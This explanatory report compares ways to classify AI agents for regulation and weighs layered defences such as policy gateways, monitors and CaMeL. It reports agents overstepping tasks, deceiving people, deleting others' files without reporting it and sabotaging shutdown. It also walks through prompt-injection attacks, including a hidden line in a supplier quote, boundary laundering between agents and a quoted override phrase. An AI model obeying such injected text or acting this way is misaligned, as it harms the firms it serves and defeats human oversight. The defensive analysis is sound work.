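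AISI drew a similar lesson from its incident and told organisations that standard cyber hygiene remained the most effective response. A maintainer reviewed the malicious code and rejected it, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither precaution was designed for AI agents. But AISI added that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. This weakens the incident as evidence for relying on existing practice, because a tired or less careful maintainer might have accepted the code.

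The agencies' advice on how organisations should secure agents doesn't settle the legal question. A government could agree with all of it and still make some of it compulsory, just as building regulations mostly require things that good builders do anyway.

### Other ways to grade an agent

Regulators could grade systems by some other criterion if a system's purpose provides too little information and a single class for all agents would add hardly any more.

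One option is autonomy. Gardhouse and colleagues cite *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), which defines five levels by the role left to the user:

1. The user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. The user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. The user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences while it takes the lead.
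4. The user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when it is stuck or needs consent.
5. The user is an observer, who can watch the agent and stop it.

The scale is easy to understand, and designers choose the level. A capable model can run at level 1 if the designer wants it to. But the level doesn't depend on what the agent can access. An agent that works without supervision is at level 5 whether it renames holiday photographs or trades shares.

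A second option is to grade each action by how much harm it could do, how likely that harm is, and whether anyone could reverse it. Reading a quote would get a low grade, placing an order a higher one, and deleting the only copy of a customer database a very high one. The gym case shows why reversibility should be considered separately. Losing a place on a waiting list is a small harm, but the agent could not put the customer back, so a sensible system would have asked Andrew first.

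A regulator could give the whole system the grade of the riskiest action that the agent has permission to perform. This has an advantage over the Act's approach because it would give the firm a reason to narrow the agent's permissions. The laptop agent, for example, would get a lower grade if the firm replaced the manager's login with permission to place one €20,000 order. But a regulator who grades actions one at a time will miss risky combinations, such as reading the customer database and then emailing a supplier.

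A third option is to track an agent's authority and reassess the agent each time that authority changes. Most assessments look at a system on the day it goes into use. Later, someone may connect it to the payment system, or another agent may pass it a task along with the permissions to carry it out. In an extreme example from AISI's exercise, agents picked up accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, which an inventory of their permissions at the start of the run would not have shown.

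Classifying agents by their authority is probably the most accurate option, but it's an awkward basis for a legal class. The Act requires a provider to assess a high-risk system before selling it, and a provider can't do that if the class depends on what a customer later connects to the system. Tracking authority makes more sense as a continuing duty for the firm that runs the agent, which would also fit existing security practice, since firms already review who has access to what.

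A fourth option is a scoring rubric, which rates a system on many dimensions and combines the ratings. It looks like the most complete option because it can cover autonomy, permissions and reversibility together, but the result depends heavily on how the regulator combines the ratings. If the regulator simply adds them up, a system that could do enormous damage may get a moderate total because it scores low on the other dimensions.

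Faroldi suggests a more mathematical approach for agents in closed settings, and treats risk as a property of the agent and its environment together. One version measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. If the cheapest acceptable laptops cost €17,000 and the agent pays €17,400 on average, the shortfall is €400 per purchase. The evaluator must know the best choice in advance, which is easy when comparing three quotes but practically impossible for a general assistant.

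The other version starts with a list of constraints and adds up the probabilities that the agent will violate them. For *n* constraints, where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of violating constraint *i* during a task, the risk is

*R* = *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>

Suppose the ordering agent must not spend more than €20,000, use an unapproved supplier, or buy anything except the 20 laptops. If tests put the probabilities of breaking these rules at 1%, 3% and 2%, then *R* is 0.06, or six expected violations in every 100 purchases. If the firm adds a policy gateway that reliably enforces the first two rules, *R* falls to 0.02 because the system is safer, even though the model hasn't changed.

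AISI's figures show the opposite case, in which the environment stays much the same and the model changes. Mythos 5 averaged 0.40 unsanctioned actions per run (17 in 43 runs), and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.06 (2 in 35). A high-risk class for all agents would treat the two models alike.

A regulator would also have to weight the violations by severity, because leaking a database is worse than buying the wrong laptops. It would then have to estimate the probability of each violation, which is hard for behaviour no one expects. Before July 2026, AISI would presumably have put the chance that an agent would invent people to deceive a software maintainer close to zero, if it had considered the possibility at all.

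### Three systems compared

These options give quite different results for actual systems. Consider three invented ones, all sold for clearly limited purposes:

- **The laptop buyer** compares three quotes and places one order of at most €20,000. It asks the manager only if the price is higher.
- **The coding agent** fixes faults in a firm's software alongside a developer, and can change the live database that customers are using.
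- **The meeting summariser** listens to calls, writes a summary and emails it to everyone who attended. Nobody checks the summary first.

Suppose a regulator uses the rubric to score each system from 0 to 3 on four dimensions: freedom from human checks, possible damage, difficulty of undoing the damage, and exposure to text from outsiders. The laptop buyer might score 2, 1, 1 and 3, the coding agent 1, 3, 3 and 1, and the summariser 3, 1, 2 and 2.

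| Method | Laptop buyer | Coding agent | Meeting summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act's present test | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| A class for all agents that act | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Level of autonomy | 4 (user approves) | 2 (user collaborates) | 5 (user observes) |
| Worst single action | A bad €20,000 order, which the firm may be able to cancel | Destroying customer records, perhaps for good | Emailing something false or confidential, which nobody can recall |
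| Authority over time | Ends once the order is placed | Rises whenever the agent gets access to the live database | Rises when someone invites it to a confidential meeting |
| Total on the rubric | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Most people would say that the coding agent is the most dangerous of the three. The Act's present test and a class for all agents both fail to single it out, because each groups all three systems together. The autonomy scale does worse by ranking it as the least concerning, since a developer works alongside it. That developer may be a safeguard, but only if the agent can't delete the records before a person can react.

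The rubric gives the coding agent and the summariser the same total, which is hard to defend. A regulator could fix this by putting any system with 3 points for possible damage into the strictest group. But then the damage rating would mostly determine the group, and the regulator might as well have started with the worst action each system could take.

Grading by the worst action gives the most sensible order, and tracking authority usefully shows when an agent's risk changes. The coding agent may need the live database for only an hour a month. If the firm withdraws access the rest of the time, the agent is dangerous for that hour and fairly ordinary otherwise. Tracking authority also detects a change in the summariser's risk that the other methods would miss. Its software and purpose are the same in a board meeting about redundancies as in a weekly catch-up, but sending the board summary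 to the wrong person would do much more harm.

Purpose still matters in some cases. If a firm used the summariser to rate candidates in job interviews, the main danger would be an unfair hiring decision. Limiting the agent's permissions would do little to prevent that, because a single sentence in a summary could cause it. The Act's present test, which is based on purpose, handles this case well, so it would be better to add a test based on permissions than to replace the present one.

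### Disagreements about facts and about legal design

Better evidence could settle some of this dispute. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use, as opposed to tests with open internet access and no filters. If the rate is tiny and the harm usually small, the case for new duties is much weaker. It's also an empirical question whether ordinary security practice will keep working against more capable agents. AISI's narrow margins are a reason for some caution, but they come from one exercise.

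Faroldi argues that risk assessment fails for agents for conceptual reasons, but part of this claim can be tested. Evaluators could take agents already on the market, list the harms they expect, and compare the list with what the agents do over the following year. If the lists were fairly complete for agents with narrow permissions but very incomplete for general assistants, that would support Faroldi's distinction between closed and open settings. The feasibility study Faroldi recommends could include a test like this.

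Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. Two people could agree that one meeting summariser in a million will cause serious harm and still disagree about whether all the others should bear the cost of compliance, or whether the law should require approval before sale or impose liability afterwards. The choice between classifying agents by purpose or by permissions is largely a disagreement of this kind. The list of high-risk uses mainly protects people from unfair or unsafe decisions in sensitive areas, while a test of permissions would protect anyone a badly controlled agent might reach, including strangers on a gym's waiting list.

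People also disagree about who should carry the duties. Most of the Act's high-risk duties fall on the provider, which makes sense if the danger lies in how the provider built the system. But the vendor of the laptop agent doesn't know whether a customer will give the agent the manager's login or only permission to place a single order. The customer decides that, often in a few minutes during setup. A rule that grades agents by their authority would have to place much more responsibility on the firms that use them, and many of those firms are less able than the vendor to judge the risk.

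## Which layers of defence an agent needs, and how much they add

A firm that lets an agent place orders has to plan for bad orders, whatever the agent's legal class. Much of the official advice on how to do this is in the joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. The guidance lists dozens of measures for defence in depth but doesn't quantify how much any of them helps, so evidence for that has to come from other sources.

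### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories and give a hypothetical example of each. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more authority than it needs. In the example, an organisation has a procurement agent much like the laptop buyer. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually start relying on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The attack triggers no alerts because the logs appear to show a trusted agent doing its job.

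Design and configuration risks come from how people set the system up. For example, they may install a third-party component without checking its privileges, forget to update the list of permitted commands, or leave no boundary between two agents, so that an attacker who controls one can move on to the other.

Behaviour risks concern what the agent does, whether or not an attacker is involved. An agent whose job is to keep a server running might switch off security updates because they require restarts. In the agencies' example, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it and nothing checks who made the request.

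Structural risks arise from the connections among agents and tools. A small flaw in the orchestrator might make agents pass the same vague subtask back and forth until the system runs short of resources. One agent could then invent a result that the next accepts as fact. Accountability risks appear when someone later investigates what happened. If three agents each made part of a decision and kept only a partial log, the firm may never learn which of them caused a wrong payment.

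The categories overlap considerably. The procurement case is about excessive privilege, but it also involves a configuration mistake (the single review of permissions) and an accountability problem (the reassuring logs). The categories work better as a checklist for finding problems than as a way to assign defences.

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. Whether a €20,000 order counts as low-risk probably depends on the size of the firm.

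### One order and eight layers

Suppose the three laptop quotes come to €17,000, €18,400 and €19,900. The most expensive supplier has hidden a line of white text in its quote saying that the other two offers have expired and that purchasing software should treat this one as the lowest. If the trick works, the ordering agent will produce a tool call for 20 laptops at a total of €19,900, and the firm will overpay by €2,900. The agencies' recommendations fit roughly into eight layers, which this order would reach in turn.

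The first layer is a filter that scans the quote before the reading agent receives it and flags anything that looks like an instruction. A decent filter would catch a crude "ignore your previous instructions", and one that checks for invisible text would also catch this line. It would be less likely to catch the same claim if the supplier printed it openly among the terms and conditions. The agencies expect input controls to reduce such risks only partially.

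The next layer is the model's own training. Developers train models to put a user's instructions ahead of text returned by a tool, and a well-trained model may treat it as odd that one supplier's quote comments on the others. But the hidden line is mostly a false statement, which a model can accept while still following the user's instructions.

To check the agent's plan, the agencies recommend fixing the permitted steps in advance and having a second agent check new tasks against policy. Either measure could stop a plan with an unexpected extra step, such as emailing the customer list to someone, but neither would stop the order for overpriced laptops, because the manager asked the agent to read three quotes and order from one supplier.

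The policy gateway would refuse an order for €20,100 or one from an unapproved supplier. This order is for 20 laptops from an approved supplier at a price below the limit, so it goes through.

Isolation separates the software the agents run on from the rest of the firm's systems. If the quote file contained malicious code, that code might reach the three quotes and little else. Isolation can't stop the order, though, because the ordering agent needs access to the purchasing system to do its job, and the order goes through that one permitted connection.

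A check on the output is the first layer with a good chance of stopping the attack. The agencies advise confirming the critical parts of an output against more than one source. Here, a short, ordinary program could take the three totals from the price fields and hold the order unless it matches the lowest. The program never processes the sentence about expired offers, so the sentence can't affect it. A supplier could still get past the check by leaving delivery out of the total. The check also works only if the manager asked for the cheapest laptops. If the manager asked for the "best value", a person or another model would have to judge, and that model might well have the hidden line in its context too.

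Monitoring records what the agents do and looks for unusual patterns. It usually comes too late to stop the first bad order, and one slightly expensive purchase looks much like any other. After a few months, it might show that the same supplier keeps winning orders at prices just under the limit.

The last layer is reversal, which can undo a purchase but not the leak of a customer list. If the supplier accepts cancellations for 14 days and somebody notices within that time, the firm gets its money back.

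So the order can pass the first five layers even when all the software works correctly, before a comparison of three numbers stops it. If the agent tried to email the customer list, the plan check, the gateway and isolation would each have a good chance of blocking the attempt, but the price comparison would be irrelevant. A firm therefore learns very little from counting its layers unless it also asks which failure each one is meant to stop.

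### How often the model layer fails

Researchers have measured the model's resistance to attack much more thoroughly than they have measured the other layers. The biggest test is a public competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, with government institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

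In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message causes the assistant to mark an important contract email as read and leave it out of the summary, and the user gets a normal-looking reply.

These attackers had advantages that a real one usually lacks. They could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But a real attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

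1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%. The chance is 5% for ten attempts and 92% for 500. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance, ten attempts give a 59% chance of at least one success.

The competition's results suggest that attempts aren't fully independent. People made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or around 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results if spread evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 30 scenarios at least once, but they broke only 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, though the model also seems to have been fairly robust in some situations and weak in others. An average rate can therefore overstate or understate a firm's risk, depending on which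 kind of situation its agent is in.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found higher attack success rates, but used a less demanding definition of success. They built copies of six popular kinds of website, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and planted persuasive messages where ordinary users can write. They ran each model 630 times, combining 18 tasks with 35 message templates, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the planted button or link. GPT-5 clicked in 13% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%, and the average across six models was 25%.

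A click takes the agent to a page that the attacker controls, but nothing has necessarily been stolen at that point, so these figures aren't comparable with the arena's. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest click rate, 17%, but it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, so some of its apparent resistance may just be inability to do the tasks.

All of these models are now old. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, as recently as August 2026. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) records no successes for attacks modelled on TRAP against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although it used different websites and does not claim to overturn the earlier result. This is progress, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues,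 2026) found that persistent automated attackers still beat the most robust model tested in about a third of scenarios when it had no outside defences.

The model layer can also fail without an attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, scores 8.0%. In one test, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

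The laptop buyer could do something similar. If the cheapest laptops cost €1,050 each, 20 would cost €21,000, which is over the limit. The agent could order 19 for €19,950 and report that it had finished. A filter on the quotes wouldn't prevent this, because the quotes are genuine. A gateway that checks the quantity as well as the price would. Using a different model would often prevent it too, since the best and worst scores differ by a factor of nearly 80. Few firms will find another layer that adds as much protection for so little work.

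### Multiplying the layers

The usual argument for defence in depth is that small chances multiply. Take a filter that lets through 5% of attacks, a model that follows 20% of them, and a gateway that allows 10%. If the three fail independently, the share of attacks that beats all of them is

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Out of 100,000 attacks, 100 succeed. None of these layers is very good on its own, and the combination looks excellent.

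Now let 2% of attacks get past all three layers for some shared reason, while the layers still fail independently on the other 98%. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098

or about 2.1%. That is 2,098 successful attacks in 100,000, which is 21 times as many. Nearly all of them come from the shared failure, so improving a single layer barely helps. If the firm buys a filter twice as good, the total falls only from 2.10% to 2.05%. If it halves the shared failures instead, the total falls to 1.1%.

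A firm that tests each layer separately won't find this out. What it needs is the rate at which the second layer fails on attacks that have already beaten the first, and so on down the line:

P(all three fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has) × P(third fails, given that both have)

Later layers will often perform worse than their separate tests suggest. A filter removes the clumsy attacks, so the ones that reach the model are more effective than average.

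The injection tests give some idea of how much less a second model adds when the same attacks tend to beat both. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. A firm might run its agent on Opus 4.5 and use a second model as a check. If the second model let through 8.5% of attacks, independently of the first, it would stop 91.5% of those that got past Opus 4.5. At the transfer rates in the study, it would stop only 19% to 56%. Korgul and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5, where attacks that beat it worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average.

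This comparison is rough because the models were tested as agents, not as checkers, 44 attacks is a small sample, and people in the competition could reuse on one model what had worked on another. Attacks also transfer mostly from more robust models to weaker ones. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A firm that uses one model to check another should therefore at least make sure the checker is the more robust of the two.

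Using the same model for every layer can easily create shared failures, because a sentence that misleads the model in one role may mislead it in all of them. Firms may be tempted to do this because they can turn a model they already pay for into a filter, a plan checker and a monitor by writing three more prompts. Different models can also fail together if they depend on the same bad material. Even a good checker will approve the wrong supplier if it receives the reading agent's misleading summary instead of the suppliers' quotes. Layers can share an administrator's password, too, or a log that the agent can edit.

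The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with the system's logs, and giving agents no write access to those logs. They also recommend having redundant agents check one another's outputs, and requiring several agents to agree before an action with moderate stakes. These last two measures add much less protection than they seem to if all the agents run on the same model.

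The small program that checks prices, by contrast, has many faults of its own, but persuasive wording can't change its result. If a layer like that stopped 90% of attacks, including 90% of those that get past all three other layers, the share of attacks that succeed would fall from 2.1% to 0.21%.

### Monitors, and what they can see

Most monitors for agents read the model's tool calls, its answers, and often the reasoning it writes before acting. This works less well if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes growing concern about this at Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

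One response is to monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. This would be a useful extra layer because it might detect that the ordering agent is working around the €20,000 limit even if the agent's written reasoning sounds innocent or never mentions the limit. Anthropic already uses such monitors in production, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. A firm that rents a closed model from a developer normally can't see its activations, so it has to rely on the developer to monitor them.

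Monitors that read text also have known gaps. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI used a language model to search complete records of its tests for signs of cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but still presents the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports a more encouraging result in its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In 25 of the incidents the agent both overstepped its task and deceived somebody about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it. An agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely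 to appear in a list of documented incidents, which makes this conclusion a little less reassuring. Still, it suggests that many firms would gain more from reading the logs they already have than from a more sophisticated monitor.

### The Berkeley profile and its critic

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has published a 55-page risk-management profile for agents that extends NIST's general AI risk framework. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind, but also criticizes it.

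By that account, the profile covers agents that subvert oversight, copy themselves or collude with other agents, and it tells organisations to treat agents as untrusted. A human should review an agent's work after a set period without supervision, after a set number of calls to other software, or when the agent asks for something outside its scope. Organisations should also assign each agent one of six levels of autonomy, give it only the permissions it needs (least privilege), and have both automatic and manual ways to shut it down.

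The criticism is that these controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". That is, they would restrain an agent that more or less cooperates, but many of the risks the profile lists involve agents that don't. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100.

A firm that runs its own tools can set a checkpoint at each tool call by holding the call before it takes effect. Stanford Law School argues that agents don't work in discrete steps where a checkpoint could go, so by the time a human looks, the agent has already made the important decisions. That objection does hold for checkpoints triggered only by the number of calls. If a human reviews the laptop purchase after 50 calls and the agent placed the order on the 12th, the firm has already bought the laptops.

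Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop the other agents it has delegated work to. If the manager stops the orchestrator at 10:02, the ordering agent may still place its order at 10:03, because it already has its instructions and permission. To prevent this, the firm would have to stop every agent in the delegation chain or have the purchasing system refuse their orders.

The critic's third complaint is that the profile relies on fixed permissions, although agents choose new tools and hand out new tasks as they work. The proposed remedy calls for some caution because it is the critic's own rival framework of 48 controls, and the article gives no test results for it. Several of the controls are sensible, though: approval before a sensitive action instead of afterwards, a dry run that compares what the agent intends with what the firm has approved, and limits on how fast and how much the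 agent can spend. They are stronger than the profile's checkpoints because they take effect before the action, but they still need to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

Muruaga tested how well such outside layers work when the agent doesn't cooperate at all. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the model's resistance to being tricked made no difference. In AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, the outside controls cut the success rate for data theft from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of work, to 0%, which is a good answer to the Stanford objection for this kind of harm.

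The gateway is less effective against other kinds of attack. The success rate of attacks that Muruaga classes as manipulation fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. The €19,900 order would probably also get through, because it is a permitted purchase. Muruaga also assumes that the attacker can't break into the gateway, forge its signatures or tamper with the stored evidence. Firms can't rely on that assumption with agents that look for ways around a restriction, as Claude models did in the cases Anthropic reported in October. The gateway therefore needs its own keys and its own machine, and the agent should have no tool that can reach either.

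## Enforcing rules outside the model, including rules on combinations of actions

A firm can write "never spend more than €20,000" into the ordering agent's instructions or program the same limit into a policy gateway. The model will usually obey the instruction, but other text in its context, such as a hidden line in a price quote, may override it. A gateway compares the price in the tool call with a fixed number, so no wording in the context can change the result. Muruaga gives the example of "always ask before deleting", which doesn't work as an approval gate because the model can ignore it.

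*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gateway that enforces the part of a company's policy that software can check. The tests used simulated customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company, all of which had the company's policy in writing. Without the gateway, five fairly small Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden tool calls, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With the gateway, they carried out none.

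The written policy was enough in about 98% of conversations. At a company with 5,000 conversations a day, it would fall short in about 100 of them. The policy is still worth having, because many rules can't be enforced by checking tool calls. A model that judged the conversations against the whole policy flagged 6.5% of them with the gateway in place, compared with 9.7% without it, although some of those flags were mistaken.

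### What the gateway does with a call

Suppose the ordering agent asks to buy 20 laptops for €17,000. The gateway handles the request roughly like this:

1. It intercepts the call before it reaches the purchasing system.
2. It looks up which agent is asking, on whose behalf, with what scope, and what has already happened in the session. It also fetches current facts, such as whether the supplier is on the approved list.
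3. It checks the call against the rules and decides.
4. It records the decision.
5. It executes the call, or refuses and returns a message to the agent.

The gateway takes its facts from the firm's own systems. It ignores any note in the call saying that the manager has approved the purchase, because the model wrote the note and may have copied it from a supplier's quote.

The gateway has to record a purchase before it happens. Suppose the purchasing system accepts the order but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees an error and tries again. A gateway that counted only confirmed orders would let the second one through, and the firm would end up with 40 laptops. The gateway that Sankar and colleagues built marks a one-time permission as used as soon as it sends the call, and keeps it marked that way while the outcome is unknown.

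An attacker who controls the agent could also try to change a request after the gateway has approved it. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) prevents this by tying each approval to a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete request. A separate program, the only one that can reach the outside service, recomputes the fingerprint before it acts. If the recipient or the amount has changed, the fingerprints differ and the program refuses the request.

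Muruaga's gateway requires six conditions to hold. It verifies the agent's identity, checks its scope (including forbidden combinations), and confirms that the request belongs to the current task and session. It also requires a working log, a match with the task the user declared, and, if the action is risky enough, an approval. On an idle laptop, 99% of these checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond, excluding network delays, so speed is a weak objection to checking every call.

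The gateway's refusal message can affect how many tasks an agent completes. In the customer-service tests, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a gateway and 68.9% with one that reported only that the call had not run. After these bare refusals, they often repeated the blocked call. When the message named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, they completed 70.9%, which was not a statistically significant drop from the rate without a gateway. The hint could also help an attacker probing for gaps, so it shouldn't reveal more than the agent needs.

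### Refusing when information is missing

A gateway should refuse any call that no rule allows. It should also refuse when a rule exists but can't be evaluated, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a rule forbids orders from suppliers on a blocklist, and the blocklist is unavailable. A carelessly written program searches an empty list, doesn't find the supplier, and places the order. Sankar and colleagues avoid this by treating missing or malformed data as an error rather than as a "no", and by refusing the call whenever a relevant check ends in an error.

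This approach can stop a lot of legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues also ran their gateway on DTap, a collection of simulated attacks on agents, and gave the agents permission to read but not to change anything. The success rate of attacks that put malicious instructions directly in the user's request fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents' success rate at ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks involved changing something. In the telecoms part of the test, where ordinary tasks rarely involved changing anything, the agents' success rate at them was almost the same (75.1% and 75.3%), while that of the same kind of attack fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. How much legitimate work a gateway blocks when it refuses by default therefore depends mostly on whether somebody has granted the permissions that the work needs. The laptop firm, for example, has to permit the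 ordering agent to place its one order, or the gateway will block it.

### Controls in more than one place

A gateway protects only the routes that pass through it. If the ordering agent can also run commands on its computer, it might contact the purchasing system directly. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that tools that intercept browser traffic or confine programs cover routes that checks inside the agent's own software may miss.

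*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a way to coordinate such controls. In many firms, each system authorises requests separately and with partial information. The email server, for instance, can identify who is sending a message but has no record that the sender has just read the customer database. In Tallam's design, a "reasoning plane" makes a single decision using the delegation chain and the session history. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) then enforce it with the firm's existing security tools.

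For the laptop order, the network controls might allow a connection only to the purchasing system, while the identity controls issue a key that expires once the order is placed. The endpoint controls could stop the agent's machine from running anything else, and the data controls could hide the customer records. If any plane involved can't confirm that it has applied its controls, the action doesn't go ahead.

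Besides allowing or blocking an action, the reasoning plane can also pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until a condition is met, or roll back a completed action. Modifying requests needs some care, because a gateway that cut the order from 20 laptops to 19 to fit the budget would leave one employee without a laptop, and perhaps nobody would notice until that employee arrived.

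Tallam has built the core software, which reaches a decision in under ten microseconds, but hasn't tested the whole architecture with a live agent. The safety properties rest on structural arguments, not formal proofs. For now, the architecture is more useful for showing where controls can go than for judging how much they help.

### Rules on each tool call

Designers disagree about what the rules should cover. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule covers one tool and its arguments, the details the agent fills in. A rule for the ordering agent might allow the ordering tool if the quantity is 20, the total is at most €20,000 and the supplier is on the approved list. The gateway applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and refuses any call that matches neither.

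Few people would write such a list for every task, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Those changes are risky because the model may have read an attacker's text by then. Progent compares the old and new lists with a solver, a program that settles certain logical questions exactly. The new list takes effect automatically if it allows only calls that the old one allowed. Otherwise it needs approval, as only 6% of changes did in tests on AgentDojo.

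Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, a fairly old model, as the agent. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of work, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. Human review of the drafts lowered the AgentDojo rate to 0%, and hand-written rules did the same on ASB.

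Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Their example is a seller who tricks an agent into preferring the seller's product among several valid options, as happens in the €19,900 laptop order.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. This planning model receives only the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes the whole task as a short program. A second, quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check rules about that data before each tool call.

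In the laptop case, the program might read the three quotes, have the quarantined model extract each total, pick the lowest number and place one order. A hidden line in a quote can't add a step that emails the customer list to a supplier, because the planning model wrote the program before the quotes were opened. But it could still make the quarantined model extract a false total. If the program instead asked the quarantined model which quote was cheapest, the hidden line could determine the purchase.

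*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. Most of that improvement came from older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may only reflect the attacks tested, and that stronger attacks that adapt to their target might well succeed.

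The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the way agents pass work to each other. In one demonstration, data leaked even though each agent followed CaMeL's rules. A user asked a group of three agents to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden line with an instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The orchestrator didn't act on the line, but it pasted the summary, which included the line, into its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model took the line as a genuine instruction and added an email to the plan.

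Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They fixed it by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels, which reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. The laptop system has the same weak point where the orchestrator passes the reading agent's comparison to the ordering agent.

CaMeL's main drawback is inflexibility, since the planning model must write its program before it knows what the data looks like. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports a much larger loss on a different set of tasks, where CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but let only 31.0% of legitimate work through. It let none through for three open-ended agents, including a shopping agent, because the planner couldn't turn their tasks into complete plans.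 The laptop buyer would probably fare better, because comparing three quotes already on file is easier to plan than open-ended shopping.

### Rules on sequences of actions

Sapien is a policy engine whose rules describe whole sequences of tool calls. In *Sapien* (2026), Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice from Acme. The policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices before it pays, to pay only Acme, and to pay an amount on the list. A rule about a single call could not specify that amount in advance, because the system does not have it when the task begins.

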